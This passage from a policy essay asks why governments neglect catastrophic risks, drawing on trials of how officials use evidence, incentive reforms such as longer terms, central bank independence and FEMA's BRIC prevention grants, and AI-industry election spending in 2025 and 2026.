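Officials can also misread good evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much school enrolment would rise with cash payments to families or free school meals, saw some results, and then estimated again.

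Policymakers started out expecting larger effects than researchers did. They were also more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups tended to move further after good news than after bad, and to pay too little attention to a study's margin of error. (Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias towards good news among Brazilian officials and did not find it.)

Vivalt and Coville calculated how these habits would affect a typical respondent who read six studies. She would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while a careful reader would expect 4.1. She would also be too sure of her estimate, with a 95% confidence range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

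Overconfidence of this size matters a great deal for rare results, though hardly at all for average ones. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the careful reader gives about a 1 in 140 chance to a result at least two points worse than her estimate, while the overconfident reader gives it about 1 in 5,500. An official who made the same mistake about the severity of the next pandemic would hardly prepare for the worst cases.

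The respondents gave some weight to uncertainty when they helped decide how to divide a small sum of real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. Those who saw wide margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash payments, while those who saw larger estimated effects gave 7.1 points more. People also made better use of a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a margin of error. Anyone who briefs a minister could easily make that change.

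### What American cities did with their own trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) looked at 30 American cities that had tested ideas on their own residents. A mayor may reasonably doubt that a study from another country applies to her town, but these cities had local results. From 2015 to 2019, they ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that helps governments test "nudges", which are small changes such as a clearer letter about an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the messages, and the cities settled legal and political objections before each trial began.

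DellaVigna and colleagues then spent a year asking every department whether it had used the tested message since its trial. Cities had done so after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. They adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly improved results, only slightly more than the 25% they adopted of those that had made no difference or done harm. In a brief on the study, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that 118 forecasters, most of them researchers, had expected cities to adopt 47% of the first group and 11% of the second.

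Whether the city had already been sending a message of that kind predicted adoption far better. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when the trial only changed the wording of an existing letter or email, but when the trial required a new message, they continued it 12% of the time. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, and the real gap was 55.

The published rates imply the following counts for each kind of trial.

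| | Message clearly worked | Message did not clearly work |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an existing message | Adopted in 9 of 10 trials | Adopted in 5 of 11 |
| Required a new message | Adopted in 1 of 23 | Adopted in 5 of 29 |

Evidence seemed to matter when a city was going to send a letter anyway, though the numbers are small. When the letter was new, a good result didn't lead cities to keep using it. Two of the new messages they dropped had improved results by more than 20 percentage points. Overall, the cities got about a third of the benefit they would have had from adopting everything that worked.

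In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked 1,713 American local officials to choose between imaginary programmes (*What policymakers want*, 2026). Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable politics added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable politics, and being able to use existing processes added 5.4. It hardly mattered whether the evidence came from a randomised trial or a focus group.

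Only 0.7% of the officials whom Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and they were probably more interested in research than most. The larger problem is that officials could recommend a programme in the survey without having to find the staff to run it the following year. This may be why existing processes seemed so unimportant in the survey but mattered so much in the cities.

### Inertia or cost

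DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to *organisational inertia*, an organisation's tendency to continue its existing routines. They describe adoption as two decisions, first whether to send a message and then what it should say. The first decision has already been made for an annual tax letter, so better wording is easy to adopt. But a new letter stops going out when the trial ends, unless someone decides to send it again.

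Cost explains little of the gap. A new letter needs paper and postage that nobody has budgeted for, but the gap was nearly the same for emails and other online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. It also appeared when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, so it doesn't simply reflect better-run cities. When cities didn't continue a new message, they sent nothing at all. If they had disliked the wording, some would have sent a different version.

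This is a good reason to rule out postage as the obstacle, but a weaker reason to rule out staff time. The Behavioural Insights Team designed and analysed the trials for free, and after it left, city employees with other jobs had to keep any new message going. DellaVigna and colleagues accept that short staffing can be one source of inertia. When they asked city staff what would most help them adopt a successful message, the top answer was for leaders to make it a priority, and stronger evidence ranked near the bottom. One respondent explained that if evaluation is not part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list".

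That answer makes inertia sound much like an incentive problem, because an employee gains nothing by continuing the letter. But gaining nothing is different from having a reason to resist, and no company lobbied against these letters or mayor expected to lose votes over them. If inertia is a separate cause, a small prompt should sometimes work where evidence and rewards do not.

### Evidence, money and reminders in Dominican schools

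The Dominican Republic's education ministry ordered schools to carry out a programme that had worked in an earlier trial. In a later, nationwide trial, only 37% of schools that received no extra help or encouragement verifiably did so, compared with 83% in the earlier trial (Agte, Morales and colleagues, 2026, *Incentives, Information, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*).

The researchers sent some principals evidence that the programme worked, and offered others modest payments or practical help. *The Role of Evidence in Policy Adoption* (Morales, Neilson and Rao, 2026), the trial's registration, describes the payments as a benchmark for judging the evidence. Neither the evidence, the payments nor the practical help had a detectable effect, but extra reminder calls raised the share of schools that ran the programme by 20 percentage points. Agte and colleagues found much the same with a second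 compulsory programme, where messages about monitoring had a smaller effect than reminders. They conclude that busy officials often fail to act because their attention is elsewhere.

Neither explanation of neglect fits this result well. Receiving the evidence didn't lead principals to do more, and neither did the chance to gain a little money. The trial shows that officials can know what to do, have no strong reason to avoid it, and still not do it. In the first section's model, such inaction lowers *m*, the chance that informed officials act, even when no one gains from neglect. The trial doesn't show that incentives are unimportant in politics, because larger payments might have worked and a principal can't lose an election.

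The city staff had rated reminders as one of the least useful kinds of help, which seems to contradict the Dominican result. Reminders probably worked for the principals because they had an order from their ministry and only needed to remember it. A city employee whose manager had never asked for the new letter could remember it and still have no time set aside to send it.

### From reminder letters to rare catastrophes

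The policies in these trials differ greatly from those meant to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. Tax letters and school programmes produce results within months, so officials can see whether they work. The researchers chose them partly because they cost little. Hjort and colleagues warn that changing beliefs may achieve less when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive, and DellaVigna and colleagues expect political barriers to be higher elsewhere. A rule that made laboratories spend heavily on safety would be both expensive and politically difficult.

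Evidence seems to have less effect on larger budgets. The economist Michelle Rao found no relationship between the results of evaluations of cash-transfer programmes and later spending on them, even when policymakers had helped with the evaluation. Better results went with larger changes in spending only when the evaluations produced them quickly. A government can't quickly find out whether a measure against a once-a-century disaster works.

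The nearest thing to a test in contested politics took place in the United States Congress. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*, Crowley et al. randomly assigned policymakers and researchers to a programme that brought them together, and found that the resulting legislation appeared to include more research. This is encouraging, but a bill that draws on research can still fail, or pass with exemptions an industry asked for.

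Governments may also prefer not to find out whether a policy works. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) found that Americans continued to support policy experiments after hearing disappointing results, but had less trust in the institutions that ran them. An official who expects this loss of trust has a reason to avoid a test that might embarrass her. A pandemic exercise carries the same risk, since a useful one will expose weaknesses.

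Cities drop 70% of the messages that clearly worked, even though nobody opposes them, but this doesn't show that evidence is almost powerless against organised opposition. Leaders may neglect reminder letters because a slightly better letter isn't worth much of their time, whereas a credible warning of a pandemic is. The trials don't show how often a minister would act on such a warning, but they are a reason to doubt that sending her a better report will be enough, even when she believes it and no lobbyist objects.

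Inertia probably carries over to catastrophic risk, because health ministries and nuclear regulators depend on routines as much as city halls do. Britain's Department of Health put its quarantine study on hold and never resumed it. The study could have lapsed without anyone having a motive to leave the country exposed, just as a new letter can lapse after a city tests it. Someone with authority could easily have checked whether the cause was inertia or bad incentives by asking about the study every month. If officials then finished it, the problem was mostly a lack of attention. If they kept finding reasons for delay, the cause was more likely money, blame or someone's opposition.

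The practical lesson for reformers is to attach prevention to something a government already does. A laboratory that tests wastewater for one virus can add another more easily than a city can set up testing from scratch. DellaVigna and colleagues cite similar evidence that projects funded by the American aid agency were three times as likely to spread widely if they used existing distribution channels, although the projects that used them may also have been cheaper.

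But routines also preserve mistakes. When the American trials tested changes to existing messages, cities adopted nearly half of the changes that had not clearly worked, and Britain entered 2020 with an influenza strategy from 2011. A prevention programme that becomes routine is more likely to survive a change of minister, but someone has to check regularly that it prepares for the right disaster.

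## Reforms that change incentives and their record

Researchers gave Brazilian mayors new evidence without changing their incentives. Argentina ran nearly the opposite experiment in 1984, when a lottery gave half the members of its lower house four-year terms and the other half two-year terms. Several countries have since tried other ways of changing officials' incentives. Few of these reforms were aimed at catastrophic risk, so most of the evidence comes from legislatures, central banks and flood defences.

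### Longer terms

Argentina's voters elected all 254 deputies at once in 1983, after seven years of military rule. The constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years, so half the deputies could serve only two years before facing voters again. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) describes how Congress chose them. Officials split the deputies into two groups with similar mixes of parties and provinces, then drew one of two balls from a drum to decide which group would get four years.

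The deputies with longer terms did more work than the others. Standard models of elections predict the opposite, because these deputies were further from their next election and had more time to spread their work over. J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, compares the groups over the two years they served together. Deputies with longer terms attended 57% of committee meetings, compared with 51% for the others, and 82% of floor sessions, compared with 80%. They also got almost twice as many bills passed, or about two thirds of a bill more each. In 2001, senators drew lots for terms of two, four or six years, and those with longer terms also did more.

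Six-year senators outworked four-year senators in their first two years, when neither group had an election to fight, so campaigning doesn't explain the gap. The effect was also larger among politicians in competitive seats than among those in safe ones, who could expect to stay in office however long their terms were. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) concludes that longer terms increase effort. J-PAL's explanation is that politicians with longer terms expected to still be in office when their work produced results. This is the same reasoning as in the earlier formula for a politician's time horizon.

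A single ball decided the term length of every deputy, so the result depends on the two groups having been alike beforehand. They seem to have been, since they had attended, spoken and introduced bills at similar rates in the two months before the draw. The political scientist Rocío Titiunik found a similar result in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas, where state senators draw lots for two-year or four-year terms after their districts are redrawn. Senators with two-year terms abstained more often and introduced fewer bills, and they were no more responsive to their constituents.

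None of this shows that the extra effort was directed at the distant future. A deputy with a four-year term might use it to pass a flood-control law or to win more relief for her province. John, a philosopher who reviewed about forty proposals for reducing political short-termism, found only a few studies of longer terms and very little research on whether they make politicians more far-sighted.

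Suppose again that a politician has a 70% chance of winning each election. Leaving aside retirement and death, doubling the length of her term makes her much more likely to still be in office when a benefit arrives.

| Benefit arrives after | Chance she is in office, four-year terms | Chance she is in office, eight-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 70% | 100% |
| 15 years | 34% | 70% |
| 30 years | 8% | 34% |

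But voters still have to notice the benefit. If they credit the politician with only 5% of it, $10 of avoided damage 15 years from now is worth 17 cents to her with four-year terms and 35 cents with eight-year terms. With either term length, she would reject a measure that lost her a dollar's worth of support. Longer terms also keep bad leaders in office longer, which is a serious drawback for a reform that does so little about voters' failure to give credit.

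### Insulation from elections

Central bank independence is the best-known case of elected politicians giving up a power they were tempted to misuse. A government that controls interest rates can cut them before an election to create a short boom. Firms and workers learn to expect this, so firms raise prices and workers demand higher wages in advance, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. Independent central bankers don't have to win elections, so they have less reason to cut rates for a short boom.

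In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with more independent central banks.

An obvious weakness of this comparison, as the economist Adam Posen argued, is that countries where people hate inflation may both keep it low and set up independent banks, especially if powerful financial firms lobby for both. Germans, for example, feared inflation regardless of what the law said about their central bank. Britain offers a cleaner test, because the new Labour government surprised investors in May 1997 by giving the Bank of England control of interest rates. Bond prices implied that investors'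 forecasts of long-run inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point. The only other change in Britain that week was the new government, and investors had not expected Labour to be the tougher party on inflation.

In Turkey, by contrast, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021 while pressing for lower interest rates, and inflation passed 80% in 2022. Central bank independence works in large part because a politician who interferes, or a governor who fails, can expect people to see the damage within a year or two. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and when British inflation strays more than a percentage point from its 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter explaining why.

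An agency for preventing pandemics would have no such number. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of striking each year under a useless agency and a 1% chance under an excellent one. The chance of going fifty years without one would be 36% under the useless agency and 61% under the excellent one. Someone who began by thinking the agency was equally likely to be either should, after fifty years without a severe pandemic, put the chance that it was excellent at only 62%. Directors could do nothing for their whole careers, and a government that abolished a good agency might never lose votes for it.

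Instead, the agency could have a target for something it can rehearse. The 100 Days Mission, which international vaccine funders and the G7 countries adopted in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. An independent agency could test itself against a similar goal every year and publish how long each stage took. It might then neglect whatever the rehearsal leaves out, much as Britain's planners neglected everything that wasn't influenza. Still, even a poor proxy seems better than a perfect goal that nobody can measure, because officials must answer for the result.

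### Speaking for future people

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill start from the fact that future people can't vote. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, they propose government research institutes on the long-term future, "posterity impact assessments" of new laws, and citizens' assemblies and, eventually, a legislative chamber to represent future generations.

John explained the first three in a 2020 talk. The research institutes would also keep an archive of who supported which policies and how they turned out, so that voters could later blame or thank the right people. The assemblies would be made up of randomly chosen citizens serving short, well-paid terms, with no election to win or campaign to fund. They would be large so that an industry could not easily corrupt most of the members. He wants the assessments to look ahead indefinitely, because counting costs for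 only 25 years would encourage politicians to push them into year 26.

Only the legislative chamber would give future people's representatives any power over a minister. The institutes and assessments mostly aim to improve the quality of decisions, and the assembly could only make recommendations. John replies that a government that kept ignoring a representative body of citizens would look illegitimate and lose public approval. He may be right, but this relies on voters punishing neglect, which they have mostly failed to do.

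Some experimental evidence suggests that representation matters even without power. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had groups of three people in Japan choose between more money for themselves and more for the groups that came after them. In the ordinary game, 28% of groups favoured later groups, compared with 60% when one member was assigned to speak for those later groups. The sums were small and the players faced no lobbying, but the result did not require changing their payoffs.

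Several governments have created bodies that study the future or speak for it.

| Body | What it could do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term questions for parliament | Still working after three decades |
| Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures | Advise from within the prime minister's office | Still working |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Study new technologies for Congress | Congress abolished it in 1995 |
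| Welsh Future Generations Commissioner | Review public bodies, which must publish a response | Still working |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Demand information from ministries and ask for time to comment on bills | Parliament appointed no successor in 2006 and repealed the law in 2010 |
| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | Investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage | Parliament folded the office into a general ombudsman's in 2012, with weaker powers |

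The Israeli and Hungarian bodies had the power to obstruct others, and they lasted about five and four years respectively. Some Israeli legislators resented the commission's cost and its interference in their work. But six cases are too few to show that these offices survive only when they can't obstruct anyone. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment to save money, even though the office had no power to block anything, and Hungary merged several ombudsmen at once, so its future generations office may not have been the target. The cases do suggest that if a president started Livermore's proposed review by executive order, the next president could stop it just as easily.

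The Welsh commissioner is the most encouraging example still in place. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner can publicly criticise them when they don't. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against a new motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister gave cost and damage to wetlands as his reasons, so he might have dropped it anyway. Courts have been reluctant to enforce the law's broad duties. Wales was also badly prepared for Covid-19, which arrived four years after the office opened. Hallett concluded that planning by the British and devolved governments had failed their citizens.

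John calls his three reforms well supported by evidence. The evidence shows that governments can run such bodies cheaply, but there is much less evidence that they change policy. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, is more cautious in its *Longtermist institutional reform report*. It favours giving future people some political representation but is uncertain how much fixing the causes of short-termism would change what governments do.

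### Committing money in advance

In 2018, Congress found a simpler way around voters' preference for relief over prevention. The Disaster Recovery Reform Act allows the president to set aside 6% of the estimated relief grants for each major disaster and spend it on prevention. A hurricane that leads to $10 billion in grants can therefore provide $600 million for prevention. Legislators vote for relief because voters reward it, and the prevention money doesn't need a separate vote.

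The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the set-aside to fund a grant programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC). Congress added $200 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026). The last column shows what FEMA had legally committed by March 2026.

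| Year | Available | Applicants asked for | FEMA selected | FEMA committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500 million | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million |
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million |
| 2022 | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million |
| 2023 | $1.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million |

States and towns sought more than three times the money available. But the programme was slow to turn the money Congress had set aside into finished projects, even before anyone tried to end it. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which found that by March 2025 FEMA had paid out $62 million in reimbursements and closed 37 grants. Applicants often need permits before they can start, and FEMA typically took seven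 to nine months to review an application.

In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC. The Trump administration was trying to end a programme that grew out of a law from Trump's first term, and called it "wasteful and ineffective", according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). FEMA planned to return about $882 million to the Treasury or Congress, and tried to move over $4 billion of the set-aside back to the main disaster fund, where it could pay for relief.

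The cancellation is consistent with Healy and Malhotra's finding that relief wins votes and prevention doesn't. But SEJ's *Disaster-Prone Communities Face Cuts and Slowdowns in Federal Help* (2026) reports that the administration was also cutting FEMA's role in general and removing support for anything connected with climate change. A government that sincerely thought the programme useless would also have cancelled it, so the decision can't be read simply as a hunt for votes. The weak electoral reward for prevention does explain why cancelling the programme seemed unlikely to lose many votes.

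Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued FEMA for ending the programme. The agency's acting head told the judge that FEMA had not ended it, "contrary to publicity otherwise". Stearns (2025), in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, rejected this claim and ruled in December that the termination was unlawful for three reasons. A 2006 law forbids substantial cuts to FEMA's functions, which include preventing damage. A 2024 spending law forbids moving money between grant programmes in this way. Other laws guarantee each state a minimum amount of prevention money every year, which FEMA had withheld.

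The ruling left FEMA free to decide which projects to fund, and even to replace BRIC with another prevention programme. By the following March the agency had kept the money in the right account, but Stearns (2026), in *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, found that it had still not carried out several parts of the ruling and gave it 21 days to invite applications. FEMA, which had awarded nothing for almost a year, met the deadline with a $1 billion round, as Aoun Angueira (2026) reported in *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*. FEMA (2026) now described the grants as a way for communities to take "decisive, proactive steps".

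The cancellation halted roughly 2,000 projects, according to the National Association of Counties' *Counties regroup after FEMA’s resiliency grant program resumes* (2026). *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes communities rushing to scale back plans they had worked on for years. By November 2026, some funding had resumed. FEMA approved more than $187 million for North Carolina, including money for BRIC projects, according to WWAY's *FEMA approves more than $187 Million for North Carolina toward hazard mitigation* (2026). But it was behind on approving major protective works in Southern California, CBS News reported that month in *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*.

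So the rule protected money already in the account, but did little to get it spent or to replenish the account. The Congressional Research Service found in April 2026 that FEMA had set aside nothing new for BRIC since March 2025. The 2018 law says that the president "may" set aside the 6%, so a president can choose not to. Changing "may" to "shall" would make the commitment much stronger.

BRIC also lasted longer than Israel's commission would have in the same position, because those with a stake in it could sue. States had applied for specific sums, and the judge accepted that losing the chance to compete for them was an injury. Here, unusually, concentrated interests in Olson's sense worked for prevention. Congress's earmarks for named local projects did better still. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* found that they were the only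 new prevention funding FEMA had approved since March of that year. Designers of a pandemic fund might therefore give states, hospitals and manufacturers grants they would fight to keep, though some of the money would go to the best-connected applicants.

### Telling voters what politicians did

Wider newspaper circulation is a reform that needs no legislation. In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (2002), the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess studied how the governments of 16 large Indian states responded to crop failures and floods from 1958 to 1992. States with higher newspaper circulation responded more. In states with median circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in the food that governments distributed. In states at the 75th percentile, the rise was about 2.3%. Richer states were not generally more responsive, so the link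 with newspaper circulation did not simply reflect wealth.

Newspapers in local languages accounted for most of the effect, while those in English and Hindi did little. This fits Besley and Burgess's explanation. State governments presumably knew when a harvest had failed, regardless of the newspapers. But local papers helped poor voters learn how their own government had behaved, so they could punish a minister who ignored a drought. In the first section's model, information raised *m*, the chance that informed officials act, by reaching voters.

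Circulation might still have been higher in states where people already took more interest in politics. Besley and Burgess compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states but not gradual ones. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg later found better evidence that news itself matters, in a study of American relief for disasters abroad. The government was less likely to help when a disaster coincided with the Olympics or another big story. These stories don't change how serious a disaster is, so the difference in relief probably came from news coverage.

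Both studies are about relief, though. A prevented pandemic, unlike a starving village, gives reporters nothing to photograph. Newspapers might even worsen the imbalance between relief and prevention by drawing more money to visible disasters. To help with prevention, journalists would need something dated and specific to report, such as a failed exercise or a list of unfinished recommendations. That is a good argument for the deadlines Hallett wants for publishing the lessons of pandemic exercises.

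### Who would pass such reforms

If legislators neglect the future because their incentives are bad, those same incentives give them little reason to vote for most of these reforms. Reforms to decision quality face less of this problem, because a minister can accept a forecasting unit without having to act on its forecasts.

One reply is that a crisis briefly changes what is popular. In 2012, a year after Fukushima, Japan moved nuclear safety from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to a new independent regulator. The American set-aside became law the year after three destructive hurricanes. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed the 2006 ban on shrinking FEMA's functions, and nineteen years later a judge used it to save BRIC. Reformers can best use a disaster by turning a few months of public anger into a lasting rule like this one, which suggests having the legal text ready beforehand.

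Waiting for a crisis before acting works for risks that come in several sizes, because a smaller pandemic can prompt protection against a larger one. It is much less useful when no smaller crisis comes first, and it is a bad plan if the first crisis could be too severe to recover from.

Another reply is that politicians may accept a rule that binds only their successors. Suppose a rule forces whoever holds office after the next election to spend on prevention, which lowers their popularity by 10 points. A politician with a 70% chance of winning expects to lose 7 points herself and her rival to lose 3, so she votes against the rule. If she has a 30% chance of winning, she expects to lose 3 points and her rival to lose 7, so she votes for it. Chile's military government made the central bank independent in 1989, after losing the referendum that would end its rule, and the bank has remained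 independent since.

But a government can usually repeal the rules its predecessors made to bind it. Chile's arrangement lasted partly because later governments came to like low inflation, which they could see. In Hungary, a new majority took power in 2010 and weakened the office for future generations within two years.

The best evidence that democracies sometimes accept early costs comes from *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), in which the political scientist Alan Jacobs compares decisions about public pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions are a good test because a government can either pay today's pensioners from today's taxes or collect more now and build up a fund. Some governments chose to collect more. Jacobs finds that this was likely when leaders felt fairly safe from losing office over it, when they believed the investment would pay off later, and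 when the groups that would bear the early cost could not easily block it or shift it to others.

Canada met these conditions in the 1990s. Actuaries warned that the national pension fund would run out of money by 2015. The governing Liberals faced a divided opposition, and the federal government and the provinces shared responsibility for the scheme, so they also shared the blame for higher contributions. Contributions rose from 5.6% of covered earnings in 1996 to 9.9% in 2003, a large and visible cost for workers and employers. The money went into a fund for people who would retire decades later.

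Jacobs's first condition seems to conflict with the argument about successors. Politicians who feel safe are more willing to accept an early sacrifice, while politicians who expect to lose are more willing to constrain the next government. Both could be true, since safe politicians can survive some unpopularity and those who expect to lose won't be in office to suffer it. A reformer might then ask a secure government for funding and an insecure one for rules. Leaders in a close race are the least likely to offer either, and presidents in that position are also the most likely to pander.

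The second condition is harder to meet for catastrophic risk, because nobody can forecast pandemics as reliably as an actuary can forecast how many people will turn 65 in twenty years. Voters have doubts even about pensions. In a 2012 survey experiment, Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that Americans gave less support to a policy when its benefits came later, largely because they doubted that the benefits would arrive at all. Hartmann found similar doubts in Malawi. These doubts leave some room for the reasoning explanation, because better evidence that prevention works could make leaders and voters more willing to pay for it early.

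### A better record or a better theory

Incentive reforms have had larger effects than reforms to decision quality. A good briefing led perhaps one more town in ten to send tax reminders. Central bank independence probably lowered inflation for whole countries, newspapers seem to have helped get food to hungry people, and even a badly run set-aside committed about $1 billion to projects such as flood walls. Forecasting tournaments have better experimental evidence behind them than any of these and show that forecasts can improve, but they have not shown that governments act on better forecasts.

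The comparison is not quite fair, because researchers tend to study incentive reforms when they are large. Reformers may also have proposed many that never passed, and leaving those out makes the record look better than it should. A full record for longer terms, for example, would include every country where legislators rejected the idea. The successful reforms either produced results that people could see within a year or two or had recipients who knew exactly what they stood to lose. Neither condition holds for severe pandemics and nuclear wars, so for these risks incentive reforms have a better theory behind them than forecasting programmes do, but hardly any more of a record.

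It isn't clear whether reforms to incentives or reforms to reasoning last longer. Congress abolished a body that only supplied analysis, and Israel abolished one that could slow down bills. For BRIC, it seems to have mattered more that the money sat in a separate account, that older laws protected it and that twenty-two states were willing to sue. A forecasting unit could have similar protections, such as a fixed budget and a legal duty on ministers to answer its warnings in public, which would make it partly an incentive reform.

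Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. State senators in Texas and Illinois draw lots for the length of their terms after each redistricting, most recently after the 2020 census. Researchers have found that senators who draw longer terms introduce more bills. They could use the same lotteries to check whether those senators also vote for more spending on levees, stockpiles and public health laboratories.

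## Money, elections and AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Lotteries like those in Texas and Illinois may take years to show much about catastrophic risk. AI policy offers a quicker test, because since 2025 lawmakers have had to decide how to regulate a few rich, well-organised companies while most voters say they are worried about AI. If the incentive explanation is right, we would expect organised money to have defeated the worried majority, lawmakers to have delayed or weakened any duties on these companies, and governments to have waited for a harm that voters could see before acting.

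### Who paid for AI politics

Companies and wealthy Americans can spend unlimited amounts on elections through super PACs, committees that are barred from coordinating with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes the donors as hoping to fill Congress with allies, as the cryptocurrency industry tried to do in 2024.

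A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, gave at least $20 million to a nonprofit in this network on condition that none of it be spent on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic's gift could still lead to more election spending, because donors who would otherwise have funded the nonprofit's other work might give to campaigns instead.

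By June 2026, groups that favoured stronger AI rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million by groups that favoured lighter ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Olson's logic would predict money on only one side, because the people whom AI rules protect are too numerous to organise. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 over disagreements about safety, so the company may believe in the rules it is paying to promote. It could also gain commercially, because a company that already spends heavily on safety loses little from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. DuPont similarly wanted a treaty that would bind its European competitors. Either way, the public had a rich ally with its own reasons to spend, and it can't count on finding one for every risk.

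AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and their backers gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't name their donors. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that Meta put $45 million into one of its own super PACs, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million into two others.

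### One primary in New York

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, 42% of their total spending on primaries. Counts that include more groups reach $27 million, with at least two thirds of that larger total spent on Bores's side.

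Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, who lost despite support from the better-funded AI network. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported AI regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety and then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Lasher was already the favourite, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. No AI company had spent heavily on him.

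In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the writer Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, points out that Bores would have little effect on AI law as one junior member of Congress. She thinks the super PACs opposed him mainly to send a message to other politicians.

Suppose a legislator is considering sponsoring an AI safety bill. She sees a one in five chance that this will bring a campaign like the one against Bores, which she expects would lower her chance of re-election by 15 points. On average, then, sponsoring the bill would lower her chance by 3 points. If voters who care about AI would raise it by only one point, she drops the idea. The network has then deterred her without spending any money on her race, and election results won't show its influence.

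The same legislator could also conclude from the New York race that a safety bill would bring her $15 million in support, about what Public First spent on Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that the industry's spending made AI a more visible issue, which could raise the reward for sponsoring a bill. Nobody has measured which effect was larger. A researcher could start by checking whether legislators in competitive seats sponsored fewer AI bills after June than before.

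Some donors lost enthusiasm. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The loss of enthusiasm is some evidence that these donors did not think they had frightened Congress into silence, although bad publicity could also have put them off.

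### What happened in November

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. By then the AI networks had mostly withdrawn from close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

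The table combines figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the spending came in the primaries.

| Race | Network | Candidate it favoured | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, with a pro-data-centre group | Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
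| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
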